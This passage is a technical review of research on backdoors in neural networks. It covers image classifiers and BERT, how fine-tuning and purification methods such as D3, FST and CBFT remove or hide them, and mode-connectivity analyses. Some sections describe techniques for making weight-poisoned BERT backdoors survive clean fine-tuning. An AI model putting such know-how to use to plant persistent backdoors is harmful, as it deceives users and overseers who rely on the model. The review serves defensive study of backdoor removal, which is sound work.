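The backdoor loss was still low at t = 1 on the path, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that fine-tuning on the smaller data set cut the ASR of Input-aware to 1.7%. When the model gives a triggered picture a label other than the attacker's, the attacker's label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that picture is at least 0.69. The backdoor loss after that fine-tuning run must therefore have been high. The two runs probably differed in more than the amount of data, for instance in the learning rate or the number of steps.

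The experiment also lacks a control for direction. All the points lie along the direction in which clean training moved the weights, so the rise in backdoor loss could be due to that direction rather than to distance. Moving the backdoored weights equally far in random directions would help separate the two effects.

### The Taylor argument

Wei and colleagues offer a short mathematical argument for why distance should matter. They assume that the backdoored weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss, so its gradient there is zero. The first term that remains in a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, is the quadratic one:

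L_p(θ(t)) − L_p(θ_bd) ≈ ½ · t² · ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at θ_bd. The product ΔᵀHΔ is the curvature in the direction of Δ multiplied by the squared length of Δ. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, the curvature cannot be negative in any direction, so the loss should grow with the square of t. Wei and colleagues present this as an aid to understanding and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

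Assuming a minimum is reasonable only if the network fits both its clean and triggered examples almost perfectly. Otherwise, the gradients of the two losses cancel each other without either being zero.

The curvature can be zero in some directions even at a true minimum. A PreAct-ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and many combinations of changes to them may hardly affect its outputs on triggered images. If Δ lies in such a direction, the backdoor loss stays low however far the weights move. The increase in loss therefore depends on both distance and curvature, and the argument gives no reason to expect much curvature in the direction of clean fine-tuning.

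The predicted shape also does not fit the measurements well. If the backdoor loss grows quadratically, its increase at the fine-tuned weights (t = 1) is a quarter of its increase at the end of the line (t = 2). A rise of 2 at the end would then mean a rise of 0.5 at the fine-tuned weights, which would not look flat.

A simpler assumption produces a loss that stays flat and then rises steeply. Suppose a triggered picture has only two plausible labels, and at the backdoored weights the attacker's label has a logit 8 higher than the other's. Suppose also that this lead shrinks linearly, by 5 for each unit of t. The cross-entropy for the attacker's label is then log(1 + e^(−lead)).

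| t | Lead of the attacker's label | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.13 |

The loss looks flat up to t = 1 even though the lead of the attacker's label has already shrunk by more than half. ASR would stay at 100% until the lead reaches zero at t = 1.6. A flat curve is weak evidence that fine-tuning has left the backdoor unharmed. The edge of the backdoor region may reflect how cross-entropy responds to scores more than any feature of the weight space. Measuring the lead would show the gradual change.

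The Taylor argument covers only the backdoor loss, but a similar expansion of the clean loss around the fine-tuned weights suggests why the network stays accurate on clean pictures at t = 2. If fine-tuning stopped at a minimum of the clean loss, that loss rises in proportion to (t − 1)², so it is as high at t = 2 as at t = 0, where the backdoored network was already accurate. Doubling the displacement should therefore do little harm to clean accuracy, but at t = 3 the excess clean loss would be four times as large as at t = 2.

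### Maximising the distance

Wei and colleagues built a removal method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), on the idea that the weights should move as far as possible. In its ideal form, the method looks for the weights furthest from the backdoored ones at which the clean loss does not exceed a limit ε. This is difficult to compute directly, and a network that moves far from its original weights may overfit the small clean data set. D3 therefore measures distance in only some of the weights, θ_s, and replaces the strict limit with a penalty. It minimises

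−‖θ_s − θ_bd,s‖ + λ · max(0, L_D(θ) − ε)

where θ_bd,s are the original values of the selected weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, θ_s is the network's linear layer, λ is 10 and ε is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label. The linear layer is the last one. It has 5,120 weights, which turn 512 features extracted by the earlier layers into a score for each of the ten classes.

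For each small batch of clean pictures, the D3 algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the last layer's current and original weights.
2. Compute the clean loss on the batch.
3. Combine the two in the formula above and take a gradient step on all the network's weights.
4. Rescale the last layer's weights so that their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares) equals its original value.

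While the clean loss is below 0.1, the penalty is zero and only the last layer moves. When that movement pushes the loss above 0.1, the penalty trains every layer to classify clean pictures correctly again. D3 therefore makes a large change to a small part of the network and uses clean training to adapt the rest to it.

The rescaling step prevents the method from increasing the distance without changing what the network does. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every class's score, so the highest score stays highest and the predictions don't change. In earlier layers of a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. Raw distance is therefore a poor measure of how much a network's behaviour has changed, and no single distance could mark where a backdoor stops working.

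With the length fixed, the distance has a simple meaning. Let w₀ be the original weights of the last layer, w the current ones and N their common length. Then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2N² − 2 · (w · w₀)

The distance depends only on the angle between the old and new weights. It is largest, at 2N, when every weight flips sign.

The results on CIFAR-10 were much more even than those of plain fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues report these percentages, in which LF is a smooth pattern and SIG a pattern of faint waves:

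| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, D3 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| LF | 99.3 | 78.4 | 1.3 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
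| SIG | 98.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| SSBA | 97.9 | 74.8 | 0.8 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 96.9 | 38.9 | 0.5 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |

Average accuracy after D3 was only 0.2 points lower than after plain fine-tuning, but the difference was larger in other experiments. On German traffic signs, Wei and colleagues measured an average of 97.3% after D3 and 98.4% after plain fine-tuning. For ViT-B-16, a larger network that they trained on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, D3 lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 points compared with the backdoored networks. Plain fine-tuning lowered it by about 1.4 points for the two of these backdoors with reported results.

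Raising λ from 1 to 40 also improved accuracy but weakened backdoor removal. Averaged across BadNets, Blended and WaNet, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.5%, while ASR rose from 0.2% to 9.4%. Blended was the most affected, with an ASR of 23.4% at λ = 40. The distance explanation predicts this, since a larger λ gives the distance term less influence. However, λ also changes how strongly the network trains on clean data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

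Wei and colleagues confirmed that D3 moved the last layer's weights much further than plain fine-tuning did. They present this alongside an example with BadNets, a backdoor that plain fine-tuning also removes, so the extra distance was unnecessary there. Maximising distance is also not the only reliable method. SAU, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers and trains the network to resist them, reached an average ASR of 1.0%, although its accuracy was two points lower. D3 kept ASR below 3% even when the attacker had deliberately placed the backdoor in a flat minimum.

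### Is it distance or a new classifier?

D3 measures distance in the last layer, so it may work by forcing the network to learn a new classifier rather than through the distance itself. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, when attackers had poisoned at least 10% of the data, linear probing alone cut ASR to below 5% for BadNets, Blended and SSBA. At poison ratios of 5% and below, both methods generally failed.

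The results for 10% poisoning conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that plain fine-tuning left Blended at 96% and SSBA at 75% at the same ratio. The two studies used almost the same network designs but different fine-tuning settings. Min and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose among settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%, whereas Wei and colleagues used the benchmark's standard configuration. Reported failures of plain fine-tuning may therefore depend heavily on the settings used.

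Min and colleagues plotted the earlier layers' features to explain the effect of the poison ratio. In a network with 10% poisoning, the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster, which a retrained last layer could easily assign to other classes. With 1% poisoning, the triggered pictures were mixed in with genuine pictures of the target class, so a new last layer could not separate them unless the features changed too.

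They tested this with two variants of fine-tuning, both of which replace the last layer's weights with random ones. The averages below cover four attacks at poison ratios of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Last layer | Earlier layers | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | Trained from its old weights | Unchanged | 94.4% | 90.9% |
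| Plain fine-tuning | Trained from its old weights | Trained | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| FT-init | Trained from random weights | Trained | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| FE-tuning | Random weights, then unchanged | Trained | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Both variants begin by moving the last layer far from its old weights, but the result was much better when that layer then stayed fixed. If the last layer can still train, it can adjust to the old features and the earlier layers need to change little, whereas a fixed last layer forces them to produce new features that suit it. Moving the last layer is apparently most useful when it forces the rest of the network to change.

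Feature Shift Tuning (FST) keeps this pressure but lets the last layer train, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. It starts the last layer from random weights and then minimises

L_D(θ, w) + α · (w · w₀), with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here θ is the weights of the earlier layers, and α is the strength of the penalty, not the poison ratio. The product w · w₀ is large when the new weights of the last layer point in the same direction as the old ones, so the penalty keeps the new weights from returning to the old ones. Across 19 combinations of attack and poison ratio on CIFAR-10, FST cut average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. In tests on BadNets and Blended, raising α from 0 to 0.1 brought ASR below 5%. Accuracy fell more for a large pre-trained network on Tiny ImageNet, from an average of 85.2% to 79.7%.

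Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of D3, with ε set to zero and the negative product of the weights as the measure of distance. When the length of w is fixed, reducing w · w₀ is equivalent to increasing the straight-line distance, by the formula for ‖w − w₀‖². Both methods therefore push the last layer towards the reverse of its original weights. One group attributes its method's success to distance in weight space and the other to a change in features, but the methods are too similar for the results to favour either explanation.

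If a trigger activates a feature that raises the score of the attacker's label, reversing the last layer could remove the backdoor by changing the sign of the corresponding weight, so that the feature lowers the score instead. Clean training adapts the features of ordinary pictures to the new weights, but it includes no triggered pictures that could restore the backdoor. The backdoor would fail because training had broken that particular connection, and an equally large change to other weights might leave it intact.

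Retraining the classifier is only part of the explanation, because D3 brought ASR below 1.5% at a poison ratio of 1%, where linear probing fails. Wei and colleagues also applied D3 to ten layers of PreAct-ResNet18, one at a time, and it worked on every one. Accuracy was highest for the last three layers and lowest for those in the middle, which probably extract features that the clean task needs. So a large change in almost any layer can disrupt a backdoor if the remaining layers are then retrained on clean data.

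The choice of layer still matters in other designs. VGG19, an older image classifier, ends with several linear layers. Min and colleagues found that FST failed when they applied it only to the last of these layers, but worked when they applied it to all the linear layers.

### Learning rates and drifting data

A higher learning rate makes each step longer, so if distance matters, raising the rate should remove a backdoor in fewer updates. Li and colleagues tested this by repeatedly updating networks on slowly changing images. They defined survival as the number of successive clean updates for which the attack success rate stays above 50%, with a maximum of 14. Each update normally consisted of five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The networks were ResNet-9 classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacks were BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

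Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survival to zero for all three attacks. But it also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures after 15 updates, from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network lost much more than its backdoor, so this result alone provides little evidence about backdoors in particular.

A slanted triangular schedule avoided most of the damage. In this schedule, the learning rate rises linearly from zero to a peak, here as high as 0.5, and then falls back to zero. One update with this schedule removed most backdoors, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the convex theorem, which supports starting with a large rate and reducing it, although the theorem does not strictly apply to these networks.

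Training longer at the normal learning rate was much less effective. Increasing each update from 5 epochs to 20 shortened the backdoor's survival in most cases, but only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the weights may settle in a local minimum, after which further epochs hardly move them. If so, the result supports the distance explanation, because how far the weights move matters more than the number of steps.

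Backdoors also disappeared sooner when the pictures rotated or changed colour more between updates. The network had more to learn, so its errors and gradients were larger, and its weights presumably moved further. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those introduced by a poisoned update. Li and colleagues think full training spreads a backdoor more widely through the network. Another possibility is that a network is still close to its clean predecessor after a poisoned update, so a small change in the weights can remove the backdoor.

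These experiments recorded learning rates and ASR but did not measure how far the weights moved, and the learning rate affects more than distance. A longer step ends at a different point, where the gradient differs, so runs at different rates follow different paths. A high rate may also disrupt both clean and triggered behaviour, after which training on clean data restores only the clean behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed their relabelling method to do something similar.

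Weight decay is a further complication, because its effect at each step is proportional to the learning rate. Li and colleagues used a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step over into the next and so multiplies the long-run effect of the decay by about ten. Each update ran for five epochs on half of CIFAR-10 in batches of 512, or 245 steps. Over one update, weights in a direction that the clean data do not affect would shrink by about 1% at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and by 46% at 0.5. Under the triangular schedule with a peak of 0.5, where the average rate is half the peak, they would shrink by about 26%. This shrinkage is substantial, but probably too small to explain why most backdoors disappeared in a single update.

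### Earlier results with BERT

The effect of the learning rate was already known from BERT, a language model that users typically fine-tuned for their own tasks. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave BERT a backdoor that made it classify film reviews containing a rare string such as "cf" as positive. They then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as a user would. ASR was 100% at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 65% at 0.00005, where clean accuracy was also about two points lower. Adding a little weight decay or changing the training algorithm left ASR at 100%, and a smaller batch size reduced it only to 99.7%.

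The attackers had also implanted the backdoor at the lower rate, so the mismatch between the two rates might have been responsible. Kurita and colleagues therefore implanted it again with the higher rate and a smaller batch size, matching the settings of a later fine-tuning run. This did not help it survive, which suggests that the high rate itself was responsible. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) likewise reports that, of the settings its experiments varied, only the learning rate had a pronounced effect on ASR.

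The same experiments show that the outcome depends on the direction of movement as well as its size. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty to the poisoned training that discourages opposing clean and backdoor gradients, so that the first steps of fine-tuning would not raise the backdoor loss. In one test, the attacker had only reviews from a different website. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, ASR was 14.5% without the penalty and 99.8% with it. (The unpenalised training had also damaged the model, whose clean accuracy was only 83%, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.)

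The penalty was less reliable at the higher learning rate and with smaller batches. It raised ASR from 39.5% to 50.5% when the attacker had the user's training data, but lowered it from 14.7% to 10.3% when the attacker had only Amazon reviews. This makes sense because the penalty controls the gradients at the starting weights, and long steps soon move the weights to where those gradients no longer apply.

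The most durable version also replaced each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of positive reviews. These embeddings get almost no gradient during clean fine-tuning because the trigger words are rare. With this change, ASR at the higher rate was at least 50% in every test on film reviews. For an offensive-language classifier, it was still 100% when the attacker had the user's data. A higher learning rate therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

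Li, Song and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of learning rates in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. The older backdoors began to fade at 0.00005, and their attack success rate fell below 50% at 0.00007. Above 0.0001, the model no longer learned the new task properly.

They also found that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's upper layers and leaves the first few almost unchanged. Ordinary poisoned training puts the backdoor in those upper layers because it computes the loss only from the model's final output. Li, Song and colleagues instead computed a loss from the output of every layer, so that the early layers also learned to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate was 56.5% for this backdoor, compared with 12% for an ordinary one and 8.9% for a model that had never had a backdoor. All the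 models were fine-tuned at the same learning rate, so the difference came from where the backdoor was. A large total change in the weights may therefore have little effect on a backdoor if most of the change is in other layers.

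## Measurements on the straight path between backdoored and clean models

The loss along the straight path between two networks' weights can indicate whether they work in the same way, which the distance between the weights does not show. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks share a basin, and one may be only a slight modification of the other. If it rises in the middle, training has probably reached a different solution. Two studies applied this test to networks that had learned something unwanted, and their conclusions seem to conflict. The first suggests that fine-tuning normally stays in the original basin and can leave the unwanted behaviour in place, while the second concludes that successful backdoor removal ends in a separate basin.

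### Same answers for different reasons

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied spurious cues, which are features that appear with the correct label in the training data but aren't part of what the label describes. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass, one network might recognise cows by the grass and another by the animal's shape, and both could be equally accurate on such photographs. Lubana and colleagues say that these two networks use different mechanisms.

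Their definition uses interventions, each of which changes one attribute of an input at random and leaves the rest alone. A network with weights θ is invariant to an intervention on attribute i if its average loss stays the same:

L(θ on D) = mean over α of L(θ on D with attribute i set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. Adding a trigger is an intervention, so a backdoored network and a normally trained one are mechanistically dissimilar. The definition covers only behaviour, so a purified model that ignores the trigger counts as similar to a clean one even if a little retraining would restore the backdoor.

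Lubana and colleagues planted cues in standard image datasets to control which mechanism a network learned. In CIFAR-10, they drew a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the image's class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing that served as the cue. These cues are much easier to learn than the shapes of animals and vehicles, so networks tend to use them.

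They then tested each network on pictures with no cue, with the correct cue, and with a random cue. A fourth test kept the cue but replaced the picture behind it with one from a random class, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the cue. The score on this fourth test is the closest equivalent to attack success rate (ASR), because it shows how often the cue overrides the picture. A CIFAR-10 network that ignores the cue should score about 10%.

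### What a barrier implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with low loss on the same data must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight path of low loss joins them. The conjecture allows for architectural symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave a network's output the same, such as reordering neurons.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the straight path between two models without changing what either model computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 has no effect on the output, because their product is still 1. Halfway along the path, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and their product is about 3. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large. Lubana and colleagues argue that ordinary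 training rarely produces such lopsided weights, so reordering neurons is the only symmetry that needs checking.

Differences in neuron order make separately trained networks hard to compare. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with and without the boxes and found curved paths of low loss between them, but no straight ones, even after matching up the neurons. This result fits the conjecture, but networks with the same mechanism can produce it too. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.90 between ResNet-18 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures from different random weights, which is about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Kiss and colleagues note that large barriers remain even after reordering for ResNet-20 at its standard width or twice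 that. A barrier between separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, unless a pair with the same mechanism has no barrier.

Lubana and colleagues also give a proof for a very small model, a single layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs the network averages. Suppose that for some input, one neuron receives a total of +1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Its outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but halfway along the path it receives 0 and outputs 0. A ReLU's output at the midpoint is never higher than the average of its outputs at the two ends, so no other neuron can make up the shortfall, and the network's output is too low. The path can be flat only if the same neurons are active for the same inputs at both ends. Networks that rely on features of different complexity have different patterns of active neurons, so no straight path of low loss joins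 them under any reordering of the neurons.

Their theorem, the converse of the conjecture, is that models with different mechanisms have a barrier between them. Concluding from a flat path that fine-tuning left a mechanism unchanged relies on this theorem, which has an important exception. A flat path may join two different mechanisms if they are equally complex. For example, in a linear model, every point on the line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical, but the trigger weight in a linear classifier is one of them.

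### Fine-tuning without the cue

Fine-tuned networks provide a fairer test because they start from the original network's weights, so their neurons are usually still in the same order. Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with boxes in varying proportions of the pictures. They then fine-tuned the networks for 100 epochs on pictures without boxes, using several learning rates, and measured accuracy along the straight path from each original network to its fine-tuned version.

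Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates produced no barrier on pictures with the correct box, and the fine-tuned network responded to altered boxes much as the original had. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the boxes. If every picture in the original training set had contained a box, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. This network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism to classify pictures without boxes.

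The results fit both the conjecture and its converse, but they do not show that staying in the basin preserves the cue. A high learning rate changes many things at once, and moving the weights a long way could cause both the barrier and the loss of the cue.

In a more demanding test, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned on only 2,500 clean pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the box in 60% of the pictures. The last three rows are for their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT).

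| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Cue on a random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| New last layer, then the whole network | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
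| CBFT without the invariance term | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |

Plain fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on pictures without the cue, but the network still followed the box on more than 80% of pictures where the box contradicted the photograph. A defender who tested only on clean pictures would have missed this. The learning rate made more difference when 90% of the training pictures had contained a box. In that case, the network followed the box on 91% of contradictory pictures after fine-tuning at 0.001 and on 47% at 0.01. Even higher rates removed the reliance on the cue but left accuracy on clean pictures rather poor, much as high constant rates did in the backdoor experiments by Li and colleagues.

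### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier indicates a different mechanism, then pushing a network across one might change its mechanism. CBFT is an attempt to do this. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- the loss on the clean pictures
- a barrier term, the average of |1 − L_C(θ(t))|, where L_C is the loss on pictures with the cue and θ(t) is a random point on the straight path between the current weights and the original ones
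- an invariance term, which measures how far apart each class's average features are with and without the cue

The barrier term is smallest when the loss along the path is 1, well above that of a trained network. This term can move the network away from its old mechanism but does not specify a new one. The invariance term favours a mechanism that does not depend on the cue.

CBFT worked well on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 71% and 75% whether the cue was absent, correct or random, and the network no longer followed a cue that contradicted the picture. A new network trained on the 2,500 clean pictures reached only 47.5%, so CBFT had kept much of what the original network had learned. On CIFAR-100, with cues in 90% of the training pictures, accuracy was 28.5% without the cue and 72.9% with it, and the network followed the cue on 46% of contradictory pictures. Lubana and colleagues describe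 the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cue, which is too strong for CIFAR-100.

With the barrier term removed, the invariance term reduced cue-following on CIFAR-10 to 24%, compared with 83% for plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate. It had almost no effect on CIFAR-100, where cue-following was 82%. With the invariance term removed, the barrier term worked on CIFAR-10 but overcorrected on Dominoes. When 90% of the Dominoes training pictures contained cues, accuracy was 66% without the cue and 21% with the correct cue, so the network had learned to avoid the answer the cue indicated.

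Lubana and colleagues take the success of CBFT as further evidence that barriers and mechanisms are related. But the barrier term also directly trains the current network to have a high loss on pictures with the cue, because some of the random points on the path are very close to the current weights, and gradients from closer points count for more. This training would weaken the network's reliance on the cue whether or not a barrier formed, which could explain the overshoot on Dominoes. Comparing CBFT with a version that raises the loss only at the current weights would show how much the rest of the path contributes.

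### How far a backdoor resembles a cue

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature, including a spurious cue. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in the ImageNet training set, leaving all the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then shifted the trained network's predictions towards "cat". An attacker may not need to alter the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball".

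A typical backdoor nevertheless differs from the planted boxes in ways that affect fine-tuning. The box agrees with the correct label during training, so a network can fit the training data without using it. A trigger usually contradicts the correct label, so the network has to use it to fit the poisoned examples. The boxes were also in most of the training pictures, whereas attackers typically poison 10% of the data or less. A network that relies on the boxes may therefore have learned the photographs poorly, while a backdoored network has learned the ordinary task well and also responds to the trigger.

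This last difference matters most for the path. A network that switches from boxes to shapes replaces the mechanism behind many of its correct answers, and halfway through the change neither mechanism may work properly. A backdoored network doesn't use the trigger to get clean pictures right, so weakening its response to the trigger need not affect those answers.

Clean-label attacks, such as Khaddaj and colleagues' example with hats, most resemble a planted cue because the trigger appears only on pictures that already have the attacker's label. The cue experiments are therefore probably a better guide to these attacks than to BadNets. They don't show what a defender can do in practice, because CBFT requires correctly labeled pictures containing the cue, and a defender who had the equivalent pictures for a backdoor would already know the trigger.

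### From the backdoored model to the purified one

The second study of straight paths is the 2024 work by Min and colleagues on whether removal methods eliminate backdoors or merely hide them. They implanted four backdoors: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a clean-label attack. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the larger DenseNet-161, and they also tested CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They then applied five removal methods:

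- ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons
- I-BAU, which searches for input changes that fool the network and trains it to resist them
- FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards flatter minima
- Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which retrains the last layer away from its original weights
- BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains on the result

For comparison, they included exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger. They added the trigger to 10% of the clean fine-tuning images, kept the correct labels, and trained for 20 epochs. No real defender could rely on this method, but it shows what happens when training targets the backdoor directly.

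All six methods worked when judged only by attack success rate (ASR). For ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the four backdoors had an average ASR of 99.1%. The five practical methods reduced this to between 0.7% and 3.0%, and exact purification reduced it to 1.3%. But when Min and colleagues retrained the purified models on a few triggered examples, only exact purification kept the backdoors from returning. They examined the interpolation path to explain why.

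The path runs from the backdoored weights at t = 0 to the purified weights at t = 1. Min and colleagues measured the backdoor error (1 − ASR) at each point. As t decreased from 1, the ASR of models purified by the practical methods tended to rise above 20% once t fell below 0.5. After exact purification, ASR was still at or below 2% at that stage and stayed low until t fell below 0.2.

Min and colleagues also interpolated between the exactly purified model and each of the others. Backdoor error stayed high along these paths, with no barrier. They conclude that the purified models share one basin and the backdoored model is in another. In their view, the practical methods stop too close to the backdoored model, whereas exact purification moves much further away. They used this idea to design Path-Aware Minimization, a removal method that computes gradients at a point partway back to the backdoored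 model.

### Testing the claim of two basins

The first problem is that the mean-based formula can give a barrier even when the error has no hump along the path. If the backdoor error rises steadily from 0 at the backdoored end to 0.98 at the purified end, the formula gives a barrier of 0.98 − 0.49 = 0.49. Any method that reduces ASR from about 100% to about 2% must produce a "barrier" of at least this size, so finding one shows only that ASR fell.

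The line-based formula that Entezari and colleagues use does not solve the problem, because the measured curves are not straight. After exact purification, the backdoor error is about 0.98 at t = 0.2, where a straight line between the ends would be at about 0.2. The formula therefore gives a barrier close to 0.8, even though the curve is a step rather than a hump. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1 and the purified end is already within a few hundredths of 1, the experiment could not have shown a substantial hump, whatever the shape of the landscape.

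The claim that the purified models share a basin has a similar weakness. Neyshabur and colleagues required the loss just outside a basin to be higher than inside it, but the purified models lie on a plateau where the backdoor error is almost as high as it can be. A flat path across this plateau is also easy to obtain, because every network that does not respond to the trigger has a high backdoor error. This includes a network that has stopped working altogether, provided it does not give the attacker's label to every input. Telling these cases apart would require measuring clean loss along the same paths.

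The difference between exact purification and the other methods is more informative, but it can also arise without separate basins. Suppose the backdoored model scores the attacker's label 4 higher than the correct label on a triggered picture, and that this lead changes evenly along the path. If the purified model scores the attacker's label 4 lower than the correct one, the answer flips at t = 0.5. If the purified model scores it 16 lower, the answer flips at t = 0.2. Exact purification trains on triggered pictures with their correct labels, so it should give the correct label a large lead. The practical methods may give it only a small one. Real networks are not this simple, but a smooth change in scores is enough to produce both kinds of curve.

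The proportion t is also relative to the length of each method's path, so the same t can mean different distances from the backdoored weights. If exact purification moved the weights 2.5 times as far as another method, its model at t = 0.2 would be as far from the backdoored weights as the other method's model at t = 0.5. Plotting the error against distance would show whether exact purification moves the weights further, moves them in a more effective direction, or both.

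### Connected in one loss and separated in another

Min and colleagues also measured error on clean images along the paths for CIFAR-10, and found almost no barrier for the removal methods. By the usual definition, the backdoored and purified models are in the same basin for clean error, and the two basins the paper describes exist only in backdoor error.

The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

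| Networks at the two ends | Barrier on the ordinary task | Response to the cue or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant, and fine-tuned at a small learning rate | None | Much the same at both ends |
| Cue-reliant, and fine-tuned at a large learning rate | Present | Lost after fine-tuning |
| Backdoored, and purified | Almost none | ASR falls from about 99% to between 1% and 3% |

Lubana and colleagues measured the barriers in the first two rows on pictures with the correct cue, and Min and colleagues measured the third on clean pictures. The third row shows that a flat path on the ordinary task does not mean that unwanted behaviour has survived. As Lubana and colleagues concluded, fine-tuning within a basin can leave a cue in place, but this does not imply that removing a backdoor requires leaving the basin.

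The two-weight model shows how this can happen. The backdoored model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the clean one has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. If the trigger feature is always zero in clean data, the clean loss is zero everywhere on the straight path between them. With the trigger present, the backdoor loss is ½ · t², where t is the fraction of the path covered from the backdoored model to the clean one. This loss rises smoothly from 0 to 0.5, so neither loss has a hump along the path.

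A precedent comes from research on adversarial training, which trains networks on inputs altered to fool them. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports joining an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one by a path along which the ordinary loss had no barrier but the loss on altered inputs did.

Training methods also explain some of the difference between the two studies. Lubana and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, whereas Min and colleagues tested removal methods that go beyond it, some of which train on approximate triggers. Wei and colleagues' experiment is the closest link between the two. On their paths from backdoored to plainly fine-tuned models, the clean loss fell steadily for three of the four attacks while the backdoor loss stayed low. Plain fine-tuning can therefore keep a backdoor, and stronger methods can disable one,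 without a barrier in clean loss in either case, so the shape of the clean loss does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

The flat clean loss on these paths conflicts with the view of Lubana and colleagues, who expect a barrier between mechanistically dissimilar networks in nearly all practical cases. By their definition, a backdoored model and a purified one are dissimilar. Either backdoors are a common exception, because clean images never contain the trigger, or the purified models behave differently but still contain most of the old mechanism. Exact purification can help distinguish these explanations, since its models resisted retraining. If the path to an exactly purified model is also flat in clean loss, the first explanation is more likely.

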